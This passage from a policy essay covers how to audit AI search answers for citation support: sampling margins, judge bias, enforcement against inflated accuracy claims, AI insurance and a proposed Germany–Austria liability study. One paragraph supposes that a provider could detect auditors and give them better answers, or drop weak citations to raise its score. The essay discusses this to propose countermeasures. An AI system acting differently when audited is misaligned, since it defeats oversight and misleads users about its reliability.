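A duty to check after a complaint, like the one German courts have applied, puts a single claim through the fourth test. It costs little, but a provider can satisfy it by deleting whatever anyone complains about, true or false, or by correcting one answer while differently worded questions still produce the mistake. A rule could require the provider to record which page it checked and to ask the question again in, say, 20 different wordings. If the error still appeared in one answer in ten, 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of catching it.

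Random audits cover the errors that nobody complains about. Suppose an auditor draws 400 claims at random and finds that the cited pages support half of them. The 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049*,

or about 5 percentage points. It is smaller for shares further from half, such as 4 points if 80% have support. The number of answers the provider gives hardly matters, so 400 claims are as informative about a billion answers as about a million.

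The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from one answer tend to succeed or fail together, which is why Khan and Bhuyan resampled whole questions to calculate their margins. If the auditor took ten claims from each of 40 answers, and claims in the same answer had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to about 8 points. Taking one claim from each of 400 answers avoids this increase, but the auditor would then have to give claims from longer answers more weight.

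A biased judge can distort an audit more than a small sample can. If citations support 80% of claims, and the judge rejects 30% of the good citations and accepts 10% of the bad ones, the audit's estimate will be 58%. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. People would have to check part of the sample and correct the rest, as Agnoli and colleagues did with Google's health answers.

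A provider could try to recognise the auditor and give it better answers. Auditors could make that harder by collecting answers through volunteers' browsers, as studies of users' clicks have done. They should also count factual claims with no citation, because otherwise a provider could raise its score by removing its weakest citations and leaving the claims in place.

### Holding providers to their own numbers

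Authorities can also act when a company advertises an accuracy it can't demonstrate. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two figures are equal, and the state called them "likely inaccurate".

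Under the settlement, Pieces could either clearly disclose what its metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the agreement wasn't a financial settlement. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one.

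The advertised rate would be very hard to prove. If an auditor finds no errors in *n* cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a single error. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. An audit that found no errors in 400 cases would show only that the rate was probably below 0.75%. Disclosing what a metric means takes much less work than proving the advertised rate, so a company that can choose will usually disclose.

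A later federal case concerned Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general content found 53% accuracy, according to the National Law Review. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic text. The FTC's final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 2025, forbids claims about effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence" and requires Workado to keep that evidence and file yearly reports. An AI search provider could mislead buyers in a similar way by testing its citations on easy questions and advertising the result as its accuracy on all questions.

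DLA Piper (2026) reported in February that the FTC had filed three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that, as Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) describes it, treats AI companies' marketing as a promise of the best and most reliable answer possible within technical limits. Secretly steering a model away from a correct answer could then be deception. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that this approach differs from the earlier cases about exaggerated capabilities. The proposal doesn't address citations, but someone could argue that a link beside a sentence is also a promise.

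A provider can escape this kind of enforcement by publishing no figures, or by promising only what is easy to deliver, as LexisNexis did with its links. Enforcement would work better alongside a rule that makes large providers publish an audited support score.

### What insurers could demand

An insurer that pays for an AI provider's wrong answers has a reason to test the system's accuracy before setting a premium. It could require an audit, charge less if the result is good, and refuse to cover a provider that won't share its records.

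Insurers can also stop covering harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business liability policies. One of them removes only the cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A business with such a clause bears the whole cost of a false accusation in its chatbot's output, so it has more reason to be careful, but no insurer has a reason to inspect the chatbot. The largest providers can pay most claims themselves, so exclusions matter more to the smaller businesses that deploy their models.

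Some specialists sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy rewards stability more than quality, because it doesn't pay out for a tool that starts at 60% and stays there. If the assessment covers only whether answers are right, the policy also gives nobody a reason to check the citations. There seem to be no published figures on whether better citations lower premiums.

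### How to measure the effect of liability

If Germany's Federal Court of Justice, after a full lawsuit, held Google responsible for AI Overviews as Google's own statements, researchers could try to measure what liability does by comparing Germany with Austria. The two countries share a language and many of the same web pages, but the ruling wouldn't bind Austrian courts.

Researchers could draw companies at random from the German and Austrian business registers, matched by size and industry. Every week they would ask Google the same questions about each company, such as whether it is reputable, from connections in both countries. They would save each AI overview and the pages it cited. The estimated effect would be the change in the share of unsupported claims in Germany minus the change in Austria. If the share fell from 30% to 22% in Germany and from 31% to 28% in Austria, the estimate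 would be a fall of 5 percentage points.

Detecting an effect that small would take about 2,500 independent claims in each country before the ruling and as many after it. AI judges would have to do most of the scoring, with people checking a sample. The judges must not change between the two periods. Naboulsi's judge, which searched the web to check citations, became less reliable during data collection. Saving the pages and scoring all the claims together at the end would avoid this.

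The researchers would also have to record more than support, because the three ways a provider might respond to liability would leave different traces.

| Response | Claims with support | Links per answer | Questions that get an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grounding | Rise | Could go either way | About the same |
| More display | About the same | Rise | About the same |
| Avoidance | May rise, as risky claims disappear | Could go either way | Fall |

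The greatest threat to the study is that Google might change its product everywhere at once. Austria would then improve as much as Germany, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the ruling had caused the whole improvement. Comparing accusations with harmless facts, such as opening hours, would help, because a provider worried about lawsuits would probably deal with accusations first. If only accusations improved, in both countries and soon after the ruling, that would be evidence that liability was the cause, though weaker evidence than a difference between the countries.

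Google may also act before the ruling, since it has already lost in Munich and Aachen. The researchers would need to start collecting answers well in advance, and even then their "before" period would include some of the effect. Google might also change its answers in Austria, if courts there follow the German reasoning or it expects them to. A new model released in the same month could change citations too. If it reached both countries together, the comparison would mostly remove its effect, but if it reached Germany first, its effect would look like an effect of the law.

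Even a sample of 10,000 claims would cover only one ruling, one company and two countries. Adding other providers and German-speaking Switzerland would show whether the pattern held more widely. Researchers could also repeat the study whenever another country's highest court rules on the question.
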